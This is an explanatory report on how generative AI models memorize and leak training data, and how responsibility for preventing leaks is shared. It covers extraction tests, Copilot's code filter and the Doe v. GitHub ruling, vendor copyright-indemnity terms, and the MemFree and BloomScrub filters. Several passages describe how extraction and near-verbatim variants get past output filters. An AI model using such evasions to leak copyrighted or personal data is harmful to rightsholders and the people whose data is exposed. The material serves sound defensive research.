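# Output guardrails and responsibility for preventing training-data leakage in generative AI

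## How models come to repeat training data, and where it can be stopped

Generative AI models produce text, code, images or sound after training on very large collections of existing examples. Most of their output is new, but sometimes a model closely copies something in its training data, such as a newspaper article, licensed software or somebody's phone number. Guardrails are the measures that keep such material, and harmful output generally, away from users. Some are responses the model learns in training, and others are separate programs around the model.

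The developer trains the model, the deployer offers it to the public as part of a product, and the user writes the prompt. The deployer is often the developer, but it may be a bank or a school that rents access. Rightsholders whose works the model copies and people whose private details it reveals usually have no part in the process. People disagree about which of these parties should have to prevent the copying, and the answer depends partly on how the copying happens.

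### How a passage becomes recoverable

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every possible next token. *The Files are in the Computer* (Cooper and Grimmelmann, 2024), an essay for lawyers on memorization, gives the example of "once upon a", after which "time" will probably rank highest if the training data include fairy tales. To write a paragraph, the software repeatedly picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model on the longer text.

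Training sets those probabilities. At each position in the training text, the software compares the model's prediction with the actual next token. It then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make that token slightly more probable. An invented novel might open with "The ferry left at six, and Marta counted the lamps along the quay until the fog took them." After "The ferry left at", thousands of other texts make "noon" or "eight" more probable, and training on the novel once barely changes that. But if the sentence also appears in forty reviews and a dozen pirated copies, training on each of them makes the same sequence of tokens more probable.

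A small increase in the probability of each token makes a model much more likely to reproduce a whole passage, because the passage's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 0.9, the model produces the full passage about once in 200 attempts. At 0.99, it does so about six times in ten. The model's parameters can therefore hold enough information to rebuild a sentence from a novel, even though the model doesn't store the novel as a text file.

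In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models*, Carlini, Lee and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of duplication on GPT-Neo, a family of open-weight models (anyone can download the parameters and run them). The share of passages the models reproduced word for word rose steadily with the logarithm of the number of copies in the training data. The models rarely reproduced passages with only a few copies, but they did reproduce some. On a test set deliberately rich in duplicates, a model with ten times as many parameters reproduced 19 percentage points more of the passages. To check whether larger models were simply better at guessing, the researchers gave the same passages to GPT-2, a model of similar size with different training data. It completed about 6% of them, mostly number sequences and stock phrases, against 40% for the comparable GPT-Neo model.

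Text that is often repeated may also be easier to memorize, so studies of naturally occurring duplicates have trouble separating the two effects. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem in *Hubble* by inserting passages, biographies and test questions into the training data at random, from zero to 256 times each. The same number of copies led to weaker memorization in a corpus of 500 billion tokens than in one of 100 billion, and a model with 8 billion parameters needed fewer copies than one with 1 billion. Memorization of passages inserted only in the first quarter of training had faded by the end, while memorization was strongest for those inserted in the last quarter. These models are small compared with commercial ones, so the directions of these effects probably carry over better than the exact numbers.

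### Memorization, regurgitation and extraction

Cooper and Grimmelmann distinguish three things that lawyers and engineers tend to conflate. A model has *memorized* a piece of training data when someone could reconstruct from it, by any means, an exact or near-exact copy of a substantial portion of that piece. *Regurgitation* happens when the model generates such a copy, whatever the user intended. It is also *extraction* if the user set out to get the copy. Memorization is therefore a state the model acquires in training, while regurgitation and extraction happen when it responds to a prompt. The copy leaks only if it reaches a user, so a filter can still prevent leakage after the model has regurgitated.

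Models memorize text during training, before anyone prompts them, and that order matters for the argument about blame. When The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023 over copied articles, OpenAI replied that the newspaper had manipulated its prompts. The economist Tyler Cowen jokingly compared the lawsuit to suing a toothpick company because, with enough squinting and measuring, one could read the day's lead article off a toothpick. Cooper and Grimmelmann answer that a prompt can draw memorized text out of a model only if training put it there. They are right on this technical point, as the tests described below show, but it doesn't settle who should pay or whether the model itself is legally a copy. Courts have begun to answer the second question.

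The same test applies to images, but the match doesn't have to be exact. When researchers gave the image generator Stable Diffusion the name "Ann Graham Lotz", it produced a grainier, slightly shifted version of a photograph from its training data, which counts as memorization. A generated picture of Darth Vader in a bicycle accident would not count, because there was no such picture to copy. A film studio might still object to that picture, but a search for copied images would not find a match.

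### The 50-token test

Nobody can yet read memorized text directly from a model's parameters, so researchers infer memorization from the model's output. In the standard test, they take 100 tokens of a known training passage, give the model the first 50, and check whether it produces the next 50 exactly. In a simpler example from Carlini and colleagues, the training data contain "My phone number is 555-6789". The number is extractable if it is the model's most likely continuation of the first four words. Developers also run the standard test on their own products. Google's report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a test on a sample of over 700,000 training documents, which found no personal information in the output that counted as memorized.

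How much training data a model repeats depends heavily on the length of the prompt. Carlini and colleagues recovered 33% of their test passages from the largest GPT-Neo model with 50 tokens of lead-in and 65% with 450. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) compared lead-ins of 32, 64 and 128 tokens and found that other text around the prompt affects the outcome more when the lead-in is short. A leak rate is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt length.

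The length of the answer also matters because short matches happen by accident. Cooper (2026), in *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, gives 50 tokens, or roughly 37 English words, as the field's minimum for a valid claim. Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues (2026), in *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, measured the problem by testing the open model OLMo 2 on 5,000 Wikipedia passages from its training data and 5,000 written too late to be in it. When the model had to supply only ten tokens, it completed 7.54% of the training passages, but also 1.84% of the later ones. When it had to supply 50, it completed 0.74% of the training passages and just one later passage, which turned out to have been in the training data after all.

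So much for the toothpick. At this length, text that a model has never trained on hardly ever comes out.

The test can mislead in other ways. It counts only exact matches, but Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) found approximate copies roughly 24 times as common as exact ones. It also shows little about how much effort extraction takes. For Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, Cooper and colleagues found evidence of memorization for 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but someone making up to 100,000 attempts per passage could expect to extract only 12.3% of the book verbatim. Ordinary users also seldom open with 50 tokens of a training document. Barmina, Schneider-Kamp and Galke Poech (2026), in *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?*, prompted three open models with everyday sentences instead and got far less training text back, though this doesn't measure how often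 commercial products leak training text to customers.

### What can leak, and what is harmful without being a leak

Books, journalism and lyrics get most of the attention because their owners sue. Models also leak code, sometimes along with the licence that governs it. When Barmina and colleagues generated text from their models without a prompt, the long copied stretches were mostly licences, code and page templates, as one would expect if duplication drives memorization. Models can also leak photographs, personal data such as phone numbers and email addresses, and secrets such as passwords.

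Other harmful output, such as an insult, a libel or dangerous instructions, can use wording that appears nowhere in the model's training data. Privacy breaches may or may not involve copying. King and Saade (2026), in *Data Privacy and Foundation Models*, point out that a model may reveal a person's details by inference, for instance by working out who wrote a set of pseudonymous posts, without any single source to copy from. They also describe language models that recommended refusing more loans to Black applicants than to otherwise identical white ones. A program can detect a leak by comparing the output with its source, if it has the source. Insults and inferences have no source to compare against, so detecting them requires judging what the text means.

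### One request, five places to intervene

Suppose a travel company's website has a writing assistant built on a model rented from a developer, and a user asks how the ferry novel begins. Whether the user sees the passage about Marta and her lamps depends on the training data, how the model was trained, how tokens are selected, and the output filter. For the next user, it also depends on the response to any report.

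The developer controls the training data, and neither the travel company nor the user can change it afterward. The developer can leave the novel out, strip personal details, or remove repeated passages. *Merlin* (2026), a paper on removing duplicates, reports that Lee and colleagues cut verbatim memorization about tenfold by removing repeated passages. It also cites work in which near-duplicates contributed to memorization at about 0.8 times the rate of exact ones. A search for exact repeats would therefore miss forty reviews that each quote the sentence slightly differently, and those reviews would still cause much of the memorization that exact copies would.

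Training is also mostly the developer's responsibility. Developers can use differential privacy, a training method that mathematically limits how much any single example can change the model. Google's *VaultGemma* (2025) was trained this way, and the 50-token test on about a million training samples detected no memorization. According to Carlini and colleagues, the method requires heavy computation and produces a weaker model, and it does not protect text that occurs many times in the training data. Developers can also leave randomly chosen tokens out of the training objective, so that the model is not trained to complete the whole sequence.

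Developers also train models to refuse certain requests, such as requests for the text of a novel. Refusing does not remove the memorized text from the model, and *An Information Bottleneck for Post-hoc Memorization Mitigation in LLMs* (2026) notes that researchers have extracted training data even from commercial models with such safety measures.

The deployer becomes involved at this stage if it fine-tunes the model, meaning it trains the model further on its own data. If the travel company fine-tunes the model on customers' emails, it adds a risk the developer may not know about. *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026) documents how fine-tuning can make personal details extractable. King and Saade warn that models best retain data from late in training, which fits what Wei and colleagues saw with their planted passages.

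The user writes the prompt, and the deployer can screen or shorten it before the model receives it. The model calculates probabilities for the next token, and separate software selects one, either by taking the most likely or by drawing at random in proportion to the probabilities. With random selection, the same prompt can produce a passage word for word in one run and something different in hundreds of others, a pattern that *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026) reports for many copyrighted works. Whoever runs the selection software can also use it as a guardrail by blocking a token that would complete a protected passage. For a rented model, that is normally the developer, but for an open-weight model it is whoever downloaded it, who may be the user.

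An output filter then inspects the draft and blocks, changes or labels it. In a variant called self-reflection, a model reviews the draft against a rule and releases, rewrites or withholds it. The developer may build the filter into its service, but the deployer can add its own and decide how strict it is. Say the travel company blocks any draft that shares a run of eight words with a protected book. The model writes, "The ferry sailed at six, and Marta counted the lights along the quay till the fog took them." Only three of the eighteen words differ from the novel, but the longest shared run is six words, so the filter lets the copy through, which is a missed leak.

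The company lowers the limit to six. Another customer then asks for help with a complaint letter that begins "The ferry left at six, and nobody told us." The letter is harmless, but it shares exactly six words with the novel, so the filter withholds it, which is a false positive. No limit on exact runs can separate these two drafts, since both match the novel for six words. Longer passages give a filter more evidence, but the trade-off remains. Cooper similarly criticizes research that counts five-word matches as memorization, because a phrase like "two cups on the table" could come from anywhere.

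The last chance to intervene comes after someone notices a leak. The novelist sees a screenshot and writes to the travel company, which can add her book to its filter the same day but has no access to the model. The developer has that access and could retrain the model without the novel, at great expense. It could also try unlearning, which alters a finished model to remove particular material, but *Rebalancing Token Importance in Language Models with TF-IDF Weighted Cross-Entropy Loss* (2026) lists unlearning among the techniques that often damage a model's other abilities. People whose personal data leaks are in a worse position than the novelist. King and Saade find that individuals have few or no ways to correct or delete their data once a developer has trained on it. If the model is open-weight, even a successful repair reaches only those who download the new version.

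## GitHub Copilot's code filter and the contracts that depend on it

GitHub Copilot suggests code while a programmer types, and newer versions also answer questions in a chat or carry out whole tasks. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, developed it with OpenAI. In June 2022, GitHub gave users a filter that blocks suggestions matching public code. Microsoft later promised to defend business customers against copyright claims over Copilot's output, but a customer who sets the filter wrongly can lose that protection.

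### Why code came first

Open-source programmers let others reuse their code under a licence. The Ninth Circuit's *Doe v. GitHub, Inc* (2026), a US appeals court ruling on Copilot, describes one of the most common licence terms, which requires any copy to include the licence, with the author's name and copyright notice. Copilot's model learned from billions of lines of public code. If it repeats a passage without the notice, a company that accepts the suggestion can break the licence without having seen it.

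Code is also easier to check than most text. GitHub hosts more open-source software than anyone else, so it already had a large collection of original code on its own servers. A company that wanted to filter novels or song lyrics would first have to obtain copies of them.

A year before the filter appeared, GitHub (2021) studied how often Copilot repeated its training code. GitHub split the code into small units, or "words", with about ten to an average line, and considered only overlaps of at least 60. It found no significant overlap for most suggestions but reported 473 cases that needed a closer look. Length did not reliably show which cases mattered, since one suggestion reached 100 "words" in a single line by repeating the same short pattern for a row of numbers.

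### What the filter compares

According to its current documentation, GitHub compares each suggestion and the code around it, about 150 characters (a few lines) in total, against an index of all public repositories (project folders) on its site. A short suggestion can therefore produce a match by completing a passage that the programmer has half typed. GitHub's *Preview* (2022) explains that the original filter ignored spaces and line breaks, so a difference in indentation did not hide a match. The search covers billions of files, and GitHub limits it to 10 to 20 milliseconds to avoid holding up the programmer's typing.

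The filter's index leaves out private repositories and code hosted outside GitHub. GitHub refreshes it every few months, so it can also lack recent code and code from repositories deleted before the last refresh. The index therefore differs from the training data. If an author deletes a project after a model has trained on it, the model may still have memorized code that the filter no longer recognizes.

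Individual subscribers choose between two settings, Allow and Block. GitHub explains that people who use Copilot through an employer get the setting their employer chose. The developers who wrote the public code have no say in either case.

### A match and a miss

FizzBuzz is a standard beginner's exercise. The program counts upward but prints "Fizz" in place of multiples of 3, "Buzz" in place of multiples of 5, and "FizzBuzz" in place of multiples of both. GitHub recommends it for testing Copilot's matching, because Copilot will typically suggest a common solution that is already in public code. Suppose it suggests this one:

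```
function fizzBuzz(n) {
  for (let i = 1; i <= n; i++) {
    if (i % 15 === 0) {
      console.log('FizzBuzz');
    } else if (i % 3 === 0) {
      console.log('Fizz');
    } else if (i % 5 === 0) {
      console.log('Buzz');
    } else {
      console.log(i);
    }
  }
}
```

Without spaces, the function is 176 characters long. If a repository in the index contains the same text, the match is longer than 150 characters, and a user who has chosen Block never sees the suggestion.

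If the rest of the project uses longer names, Copilot might follow that style and write "count" for "i" and "limit" for "n". The program would work the same, but those two names occur so often that the longest run of text the two versions share would be only 46 characters. A filter that looks for 150 matching characters would let the second version through, even though it is a near-verbatim copy.

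Copilot's current filter might do better than that. According to GitHub's settings page, the Block setting also hides "a near match", though the page doesn't define the term. Codeium, a rival maker of code assistants, reported that Copilot had produced a near copy of restrictively licensed code with the filter on. Codeium had a commercial interest in that result, and GitHub may have changed the filter since.

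Blocking the first version is probably a false positive. Many people have written this function independently in almost the same way, so a match is weak evidence that Copilot copied anybody.

### Showing the source instead

GitHub acknowledged in 2022 that blocking didn't suit every use. The following year, GitHub (2023) began testing a feature called code referencing, which lists the repositories where a matching suggestion appears, along with their licences. It is now generally available to users who choose Allow. When a user accepts a matching suggestion in the editor, Copilot logs the addresses of the matching files and any licence it found. It doesn't check code the user wrote or suggestions the user has altered.

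The programmer still has to decide what to do with the information. In one of GitHub's sample log entries for FizzBuzz, two files match the suggested code. One is under the GPL-3.0 licence, which broadly requires anyone who distributes a program containing the code to share that program's source on the same terms. Copilot found no licence for the other. Someone else may have written the function first, so even a programmer who follows the log could credit the wrong person.

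Coding agents make the Block setting less useful. According to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent supports code referencing* (2026), this agent has no Block mode. Even if a company has chosen Block, the agent keeps the matching code and records the match in its session log. That record helps only if somebody reads it, and a person may look only at the finished result because the agent works by itself. A GitHub policy table lists two Copilot products as able to label matches but not block them.

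GitHub puts matches at less than one percent of suggestions. At half a percent, a programmer who gets 200 suggestions a day would still see about one match a day. The true rate of leakage could be higher or lower than GitHub's figure, which includes commonplace code that Copilot didn't need to memorize and leaves out copies that the search can't recognize.

### Doe v. GitHub

In 2022 a group of programmers sued GitHub, Microsoft and OpenAI, seeking to represent everyone whose public code Copilot might repeat. In their complaint, which HackerNoon republished, they describe the filter as a response to public criticism and point out that the user controls it.

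The programmers relied on section 1202(b) of the US Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998, which forbids removing "copyright management information", such as an author's name or a licence notice, from a work. The complaint gives examples of Copilot reproducing the programmers' code "essentially verbatim" without those notices. Judge Jon Tigar dismissed the claim in 2024. He read the law as applying only to identical copies and found that the programmers hadn't plausibly alleged any, according to *Judge Tigar dismisses DMCA claims for CMI in Doe 1 v. GitHub* (2024), on the blog Chat GPT Is Eating the World. He let their breach-of-contract claims continue.

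The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal on 16 September 2026. It accepted that the programmers faced a substantial enough risk of injury to sue, but held that, on the facts they alleged, Copilot creates new works that never had notices rather than removing notices from an existing copy. The court declined to consider their theory about what went into Copilot, as opposed to what came out, because they had forfeited it. Two contract claims remain.

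Mullin (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation in *Victory! Appeals Court Rejects Expansive New Copyright Claim*, called the decision a big win for internet users and programmers. The foundation is a digital-rights group that filed a brief in the case. The win is narrower for companies that ship Copilot's code. By the time of the appeal, the lawsuit contained no claim of ordinary copyright infringement, so the court did not decide whether a near-verbatim suggestion infringes. A programmer who finds her code in a company's product could still sue that company for copying it.

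### What Microsoft promises to pay for

Under its Customer Copyright Commitment, Microsoft will defend a customer who is sued for copyright infringement over the output of a covered AI product, and will pay any adverse judgment. Microsoft's published contract terms also cover other intellectual property claims, except trademark claims, and release the customer from its usual duty to defend Microsoft against such claims. The commitment is for paying businesses and excludes free and consumer products.

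To keep this protection, a customer must not interfere with the product's filters or other safety systems. It must not use the output in a way that it knows, or should know, is likely to infringe someone's rights. It must also have sufficient rights to its inputs to the model, including any data it used to customize the model.

That last requirement is harder to meet than it sounds. Michael Cherry, an analyst at the research firm Directions on Microsoft, objected that people often won't realize they lack the right to use some material (InfoQ, 2023). He gave the example of fair use, the American exception that allows some copying without permission and whose limits are hard to judge. An employee who pastes a competitor's manual into a prompt might think it harmless and still put the company's protection at risk.

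### The measures a customer must keep in place

Customers who can configure the safety systems themselves have more to do. The travel company from the previous section would be one of them if it built its writing assistant on Azure OpenAI, a Microsoft service that lets businesses build products on OpenAI's models. Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* sets out the measures that the company would need:

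| Measure | What the customer must do |
|---|---|
| Standing instruction | Tell the model, in text that accompanies every request, to avoid copyright infringement |
| Testing | Test the product for output of other people's content, address any significant and continuing reproduction, and keep the report |
| Protected-text filter | Set it to block matches |
| Protected-code filter, for products that generate code | Set it to block matches, or to label them and then follow the cited licence |
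| Filter against attempts to defeat the model's restrictions | Set it to block, for open-ended text or code |

If the novelist sued, the travel company would have to prove that it had done all this before Microsoft took over its defence. Some deployers make their product faster by showing users text while the filter is still checking it. If the travel company did this and the filter then flagged a passage as protected text, Microsoft wouldn't cover that passage. For flagged code, the customer can still be covered if it complies with the cited licence.

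To be protected, GitHub Copilot customers must either choose Block or comply with the licences that Copilot cites. An earlier contract, Microsoft's *GitHub Offerings*, protected only those who chose Block. GitHub relaxed this requirement for customers on its Business and Enterprise plans when it made code referencing generally available. Companies can't block matches in the coding agent, so they presumably have to comply with the licences in the agent's logs to stay protected.

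GitHub moved its direct customers to new AI terms on 5 March 2026, which Microsoft's *Summary of Changes* describes as similar to Microsoft's own. The summary runs to 15 November 2026 and lists no change to the Commitment itself, although Microsoft clarified its definition of a covered product in August.

Microsoft also sells the filters it requires, and deployers can use them with their own products. Its protected-material service checks a model's output for known song lyrics, articles, recipes and selected web content, and a companion service checks for code from GitHub. However, Microsoft warns that the code service's index is current only to 6 April 2023, so the service will miss matches to code published after that date. GitHub, by contrast, refreshes Copilot's index every few months.

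A novel about a ferry doesn't fit neatly into any of those text categories, so the filter may well miss it. The travel company would still have met the condition, because Microsoft requires it to run the filter but doesn't require the filter to succeed. The customer therefore pays for a bad setting, and Microsoft mostly pays for a weak filter. That division seems sensible because each side pays for the part it controls, although the novelist's text has leaked in either case.

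### How Google, OpenAI and Anthropic divide the risk

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also promise to protect business customers, with different exceptions. Google Cloud makes two promises, one about its training data and another about generated output. For example, a novelist could complain that Google copied her book to train a model, and separately that the model repeated it to a customer. The first promise applies regardless of what data Google used.

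The promise about output has more conditions. It covers only paid use of services on a list that Google Cloud publishes, according to contract language in Law Insider's *Generated Output Clause Samples*. It doesn't cover output that a customer uses after the rightsholder has notified it of a claim. So if the travel company ran on Google's models, any use of the passage after it received the novelist's letter would be at its own expense.

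Under OpenAI's *Service Terms*, a customer loses protection if it or its end users disabled, ignored or failed to use OpenAI's filtering and citation features, or if any of them knew or should have known that the output was likely to infringe. Read literally, this means a company could lose its protection if a stranger deliberately extracts song lyrics from its chatbot. Microsoft's corresponding condition refers only to what the customer knows.

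OpenAI also excludes cases where someone modifies the output or combines it with products from elsewhere, according to terms quoted by ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. Programmers routinely do both, so a strict reading would exclude much ordinary work. Anthropic's terms had similar exclusions when it introduced its own promise, according to JD Supra's *Anthropic Joins the Party, Offers Copyright Shield to Enterprise AI Customers*.

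Anthropic's current promise, as ConductAtlas quotes it, covers output from authorized use. In return, ConductAtlas reports, customers must defend Anthropic against claims over their inputs and over use that breaks Anthropic's policies, even when the offender is one of their own users. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms* divide legal compliance similarly. Anthropic must obey the laws that apply to providing the service, and the customer must obey those that apply to using it.

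Google also stops some copying before it reaches the deployer. When companies send requests to its Gemini models through the Gemini API, a response can break off with the code "RECITATION". Google's *Troubleshooting guide* explains only that the output may resemble certain data, and advises customers to change the prompt. The deployer then has to decide what to show a user whose answer has stopped halfway. A check for resemblance also can't establish who has permission to use a text, so a publisher that asks for passages from its own books could be blocked in the same way as someone copying them illegally.

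### What the deployer still has to answer for

In June 2026, Microsoft's terms made the customer "solely responsible" for any application it builds with the company's AI services, including its compliance with the law. The Commitment is an exception, but it covers only intellectual property. If the travel company trained its assistant further on customers' emails and the assistant then revealed someone's home address, the Commitment would not cover a privacy complaint.

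Within their limits, these contracts probably reduce leakage, because they give businesses a financial reason to keep the filters on. They give no such reason to a programmer on Copilot's free plan, who has no protection to lose by choosing Allow. Developers and deployers already share responsibility through these contracts, although the developer writes most of the terms.

Rightsholders are not parties to these contracts. The novelist can sue the travel company even if it ran every filter on Microsoft's list, and its contract with Microsoft is no defense against her claim. If she wins, the contract helps determine which company pays. It gives her no right to see the test report, have her book added to the index, or require anyone to turn on a filter.

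## Matching output against an index of protected text: MemFree and BloomScrub

A company that wants to protect books and articles the way Copilot's filter protects code has to check every draft against a collection that may be hundreds of gigabytes, without keeping users waiting. Two research systems, MemFree and BloomScrub, do this with a Bloom filter, a compact index that records which passages a collection contains without storing their text. MemFree blocks copying token by token while the model writes, whereas BloomScrub has a model reword the copied parts once the draft is complete.

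### How a Bloom filter works

Burton Howard Bloom devised the Bloom filter in 1970. To build one for protected text, software first cuts the text into n-grams, which are overlapping runs of n consecutive words, tokens or characters. With runs of eight words, the ferry novel gives "The ferry left at six, and Marta counted", then "ferry left at six, and Marta counted the", and so on to the last page.

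The filter is a long row of bits, all 0 at the start. To store an n-gram, the software runs it through several hash functions, formulas that turn any text into a position in the row. The same text always gives the same positions, while similar texts give unrelated ones. Suppose a filter has 20 bits and three hash functions, and the novel's first eight words give positions 3, 11 and 17. The software sets those three bits to 1 and moves on to the next n-gram.

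Checking a draft works the same way. The customer's complaint letter contains "The ferry left at six, and nobody told", which might give positions 3, 8 and 14. If bit 8 is 0, the phrase isn't in the collection, because storing it would have set that bit to 1. If all three bits are 1, the phrase is probably in the collection, but other phrases may have set those bits. So a Bloom filter never misses a stored n-gram, but it sometimes reports a match for one that isn't stored.

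*Extending the Applicability of Bloom Filters by Relaxing their Parameter Constraints* (2025) sets out how often that happens. Let n now stand for the number of stored items, m for the number of bits and k for the number of hash functions. Storing everything means setting a bit kn times. A particular bit escapes each time with probability 1 − 1/m, so it is still 0 at the end with probability (1 − 1/m)^(kn), which is very close to e^(−kn/m). It is 1 with probability 1 − e^(−kn/m). A false positive needs all k positions to be 1, and the probability of that is about:

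(1 − e^(−kn/m))^k

A filter for one billion n-grams occupies 1.25 gigabytes at 10 bits per n-gram, and with seven hash functions its false-positive rate is about 0.8%. A draft that needs 500 checks would then produce about four false hits even if it copied nothing. At 20 bits per n-gram and 14 hash functions, the filter grows to 2.5 gigabytes and the rate falls to about 0.007%, or roughly one false hit in 30 such drafts. Both hash-function counts follow the lecture notes *Algorithms for Massive Data* (2023), which put the best number at about 0.69 times the number of bits per item.

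Because the filter holds no readable text, a publisher could give the travel company a filter of its whole catalogue without handing over the books. But a match doesn't reveal which book the text came from, so the company couldn't show users a source, as Copilot can. An ordinary Bloom filter also doesn't allow deletions, since clearing a bit might erase other entries. If the publisher later licensed one of its novels, someone would have to rebuild the filter without it.

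### MemFree: blocking the tenth token

Ippolito, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *Preventing Verbatim Memorization in Language Models Gives a False Sense of Privacy*, built MemFree to find out how much an exact-match filter can achieve. MemFree checks the output before each token is added. If the next token would complete a stored sequence of ten tokens, the software sets that token's probability to zero, and the model generates a different one. The more obvious design checks each finished answer and runs the model again if it matches, but this fails when the model assigns a memorized passage such a high probability that it keeps producing the same text.

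Suppose for simplicity that each word is one token. The model has written "The ferry left at six, and Marta counted the", and its next word would be "lamps". That would complete a stored ten-word run, so the software blocks it and the model writes "lights" instead. Every later ten-word run in the sentence includes "lights", so none of them can match. The finished sentence is "The ferry left at six, and Marta counted the lights along the quay until the fog took them", which has seventeen of its eighteen words in common with the novelist's.

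The researchers tested MemFree on GPT-Neo, whose training data, about 800 gigabytes, is public. A filter covering every ten-token run in that data would have taken 40.5 gigabytes. They reduced it to 1.6 gigabytes by leaving out runs that seldom recur, which models are less likely to memorize. The filter used seven hash functions, had a false-positive rate of about 1%, and could perform 10,000 checks in about 50 milliseconds on one processor core.

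They then ran the 50-token test on 30,000 training passages. The largest version completed more than 12,000 of them word for word without MemFree, and only four with it. Those four were too rare in the training data to be in the filter.

MemFree still let near-verbatim copies through. It made the output less similar to the training text overall, but some passages survived with a misspelling, an altered space or "&" in place of "and". In 0.16% of cases, the output was noticeably closer to the original than without the filter. Ippolito and colleagues also found that users could easily get round exact-match filters, including Copilot's. Even without a filter, counting close matches as well as identical ones raised the number of memorized passages, doubling it in the worst case.

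More recent results on larger models are weaker still. In *Anchored Decoding*, He, Hayase and colleagues (2026) tested MemFree on Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen 2.5 72B and Llama 4 Scout, using passages from 16 copyrighted novels. They paired each model with each of two others trained only on openly licensed text. MemFree met the target of closing at least 75% of the gap in copying between the paired models in only one of the six pairs. Even in that pair the writing suffered, with web searches supporting 37% of the factual claims in biographies written with MemFree, against 53% with the researchers' own method, which relies on a second model. MemFree hardly slowed the model down. The comparison may be a little unfair to MemFree, because its blocklist held a single retrieved passage for each prompt instead of a full index.

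### BloomScrub: find, rewrite and check again

MemFree can change only one token at a time and leaves the earlier words as they were. BloomScrub, which Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) describe in *Certified Mitigation of Worst-Case LLM Copyright Infringement*, can rewrite the whole answer.

BloomScrub's Bloom filter stores every run of 25 characters in the protected collection, ignoring differences in capitals, spacing and punctuation. The software moves along the draft one character at a time and joins consecutive matches, so 30 matches in a row make a quote of 54 characters. If the longest quote reaches a set limit, which was 50 characters in the main tests, the software sends the draft to a model with instructions to paraphrase the text and completely rewrite that quote. It then checks the new version and, if necessary, sends it back, up to five times. If a long quote still remains, the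 system can refuse to answer, a step called abstention.

The sentence about Marta is 88 characters long, so an exact copy would go to the rewriting model. The model might rewrite it as "On the six o'clock boat, Marta kept a tally of the quayside lights till mist hid them," which would pass.

MemFree needs the model's token probabilities, so the travel company would normally have to ask the developer for it. The company could run BloomScrub itself on a rented model, since that method needs only the finished text. This weakens one argument for leaving the whole job to developers, although somebody still has to collect the books and build the filter.

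### What the tests measured

Zhang and colleagues adapted their tests from *Evaluating Copyright Takedown Methods for Language Models* (2024). They used one collection of 28,000 New York Times articles and another of 10,000 articles from CNN and the Daily Mail. To make copying likely, they trained Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open-weight model, on the articles, then had it continue each article from the first 200 tokens. The leak rates below are therefore useful for comparing methods, but they don't show how often a commercial product leaks.

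The table compares BloomScrub with MemFree, with a standing instruction not to reproduce protected text, and with R-CAD. R-CAD compares the model's token probabilities with and without the protected passage in its context, then lowers the probability of the tokens that the passage favours. Another model graded the answers from 1 to 5, where higher scores are always better. In each cell, the first figure is for the New York Times collection and the second is for the CNN and Daily Mail collection.

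| Method | Answers with a quote over 50 characters | Answers with a quote over 100 characters | Relevance | Faithfulness to the article | Absence of invented details |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 62.5% / 58.3% | 20.0% / 22.7% | 3.0 / 3.5 | 2.2 / 2.8 | 2.3 / 2.9 |
| Standing instruction | 63.7% / 57.2% | 20.0% / 19.1% | 2.9 / 3.3 | 2.3 / 2.6 | 2.3 / 2.7 |
| MemFree | 33.4% / 24.1% | 0.7% / 2.9% | 2.8 / 3.4 | 2.0 / 2.7 | 2.2 / 2.8 |
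| R-CAD | 55.0% / 43.6% | 13.2% / 13.0% | 2.6 / 2.7 | 2.0 / 2.4 | 1.8 / 2.2 |
| BloomScrub | 10.9% / 5.6% | 0.0% / 0.1% | 2.9 / 3.3 | 2.1 / 2.5 | 2.1 / 2.5 |
| BloomScrub with abstention | 0.0% / 0.0% | 0.0% / 0.0% | 2.6 / 3.1 | 2.0 / 2.4 | 2.4 / 2.6 |

The standing instruction made almost no difference. This is a little worrying because Microsoft requires one from customers who want its copyright protection. However, a small model just trained on news articles may follow instructions less well than a commercial one.

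The researchers set MemFree to block runs of only six tokens, yet a third of its answers about the Times articles still contained a quote of more than 50 characters. This is probably because their measurement ignored spacing and punctuation, while MemFree treats text with a stray space as new. For example, one of its sentences reads "Bill is forecast to approach Bermuda" with an extra space and the "ed" missing from "forecasted", which a reader would see as a copied sentence with a typing error.

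BloomScrub did much better on leakage, partly because it showed the rewriting model which quotes to change. When the researchers asked for a paraphrase without pointing out the quotes, the share of answers with a quote longer than 50 characters rose from 10.9% to 16.8% for the Times articles and from 5.6% to 12.1% for the others.

The loss of quality is harder to judge. On factual questions about the articles, BloomScrub scored within a tenth of a percentage point of the unprotected model. However, its continuations of the CNN and Daily Mail articles were less faithful and contained more invented details. Some drop in faithfulness is inevitable, because the measure is based on agreement with the real article, and a word-for-word copy agrees perfectly. The invented details are a real loss of quality. One sample answer about a vaccine trial includes the claim that 70% of vaccinated men had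 a significant reduction in genital warts, "resulting in an 89% decrease", which makes little sense.

Rewriting also takes time. Zhang and colleagues counted rewrites rather than seconds, and found that stricter limits required more of them. Each rewrite generates the whole answer again, so an answer that needs two takes roughly three times the computation if the rewriting model is the same size as the original. BloomScrub also needs the complete draft, so the deployer can't show the answer as the model writes it, which many chatbots do. For a chatbot that answers in real time, the delay may matter more than the quality scores.

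### What "certified" covers

The word "certified" in the paper's title refers to a narrow guarantee that applies only with abstention switched on. No answer the system releases will contain an unbroken quote from the indexed collection longer than the chosen limit, ignoring capitals, spacing and punctuation. This holds for any model and prompt because the Bloom filter can't miss a stored run, and the system withholds every draft in which a long quote remains.

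The guarantee requires refusals. The system presumably refused about one in nine of the Times prompts to get from 10.9% to zero. Ordinary users would see far fewer refusals, since these prompts were the openings of articles that the model had just trained on.

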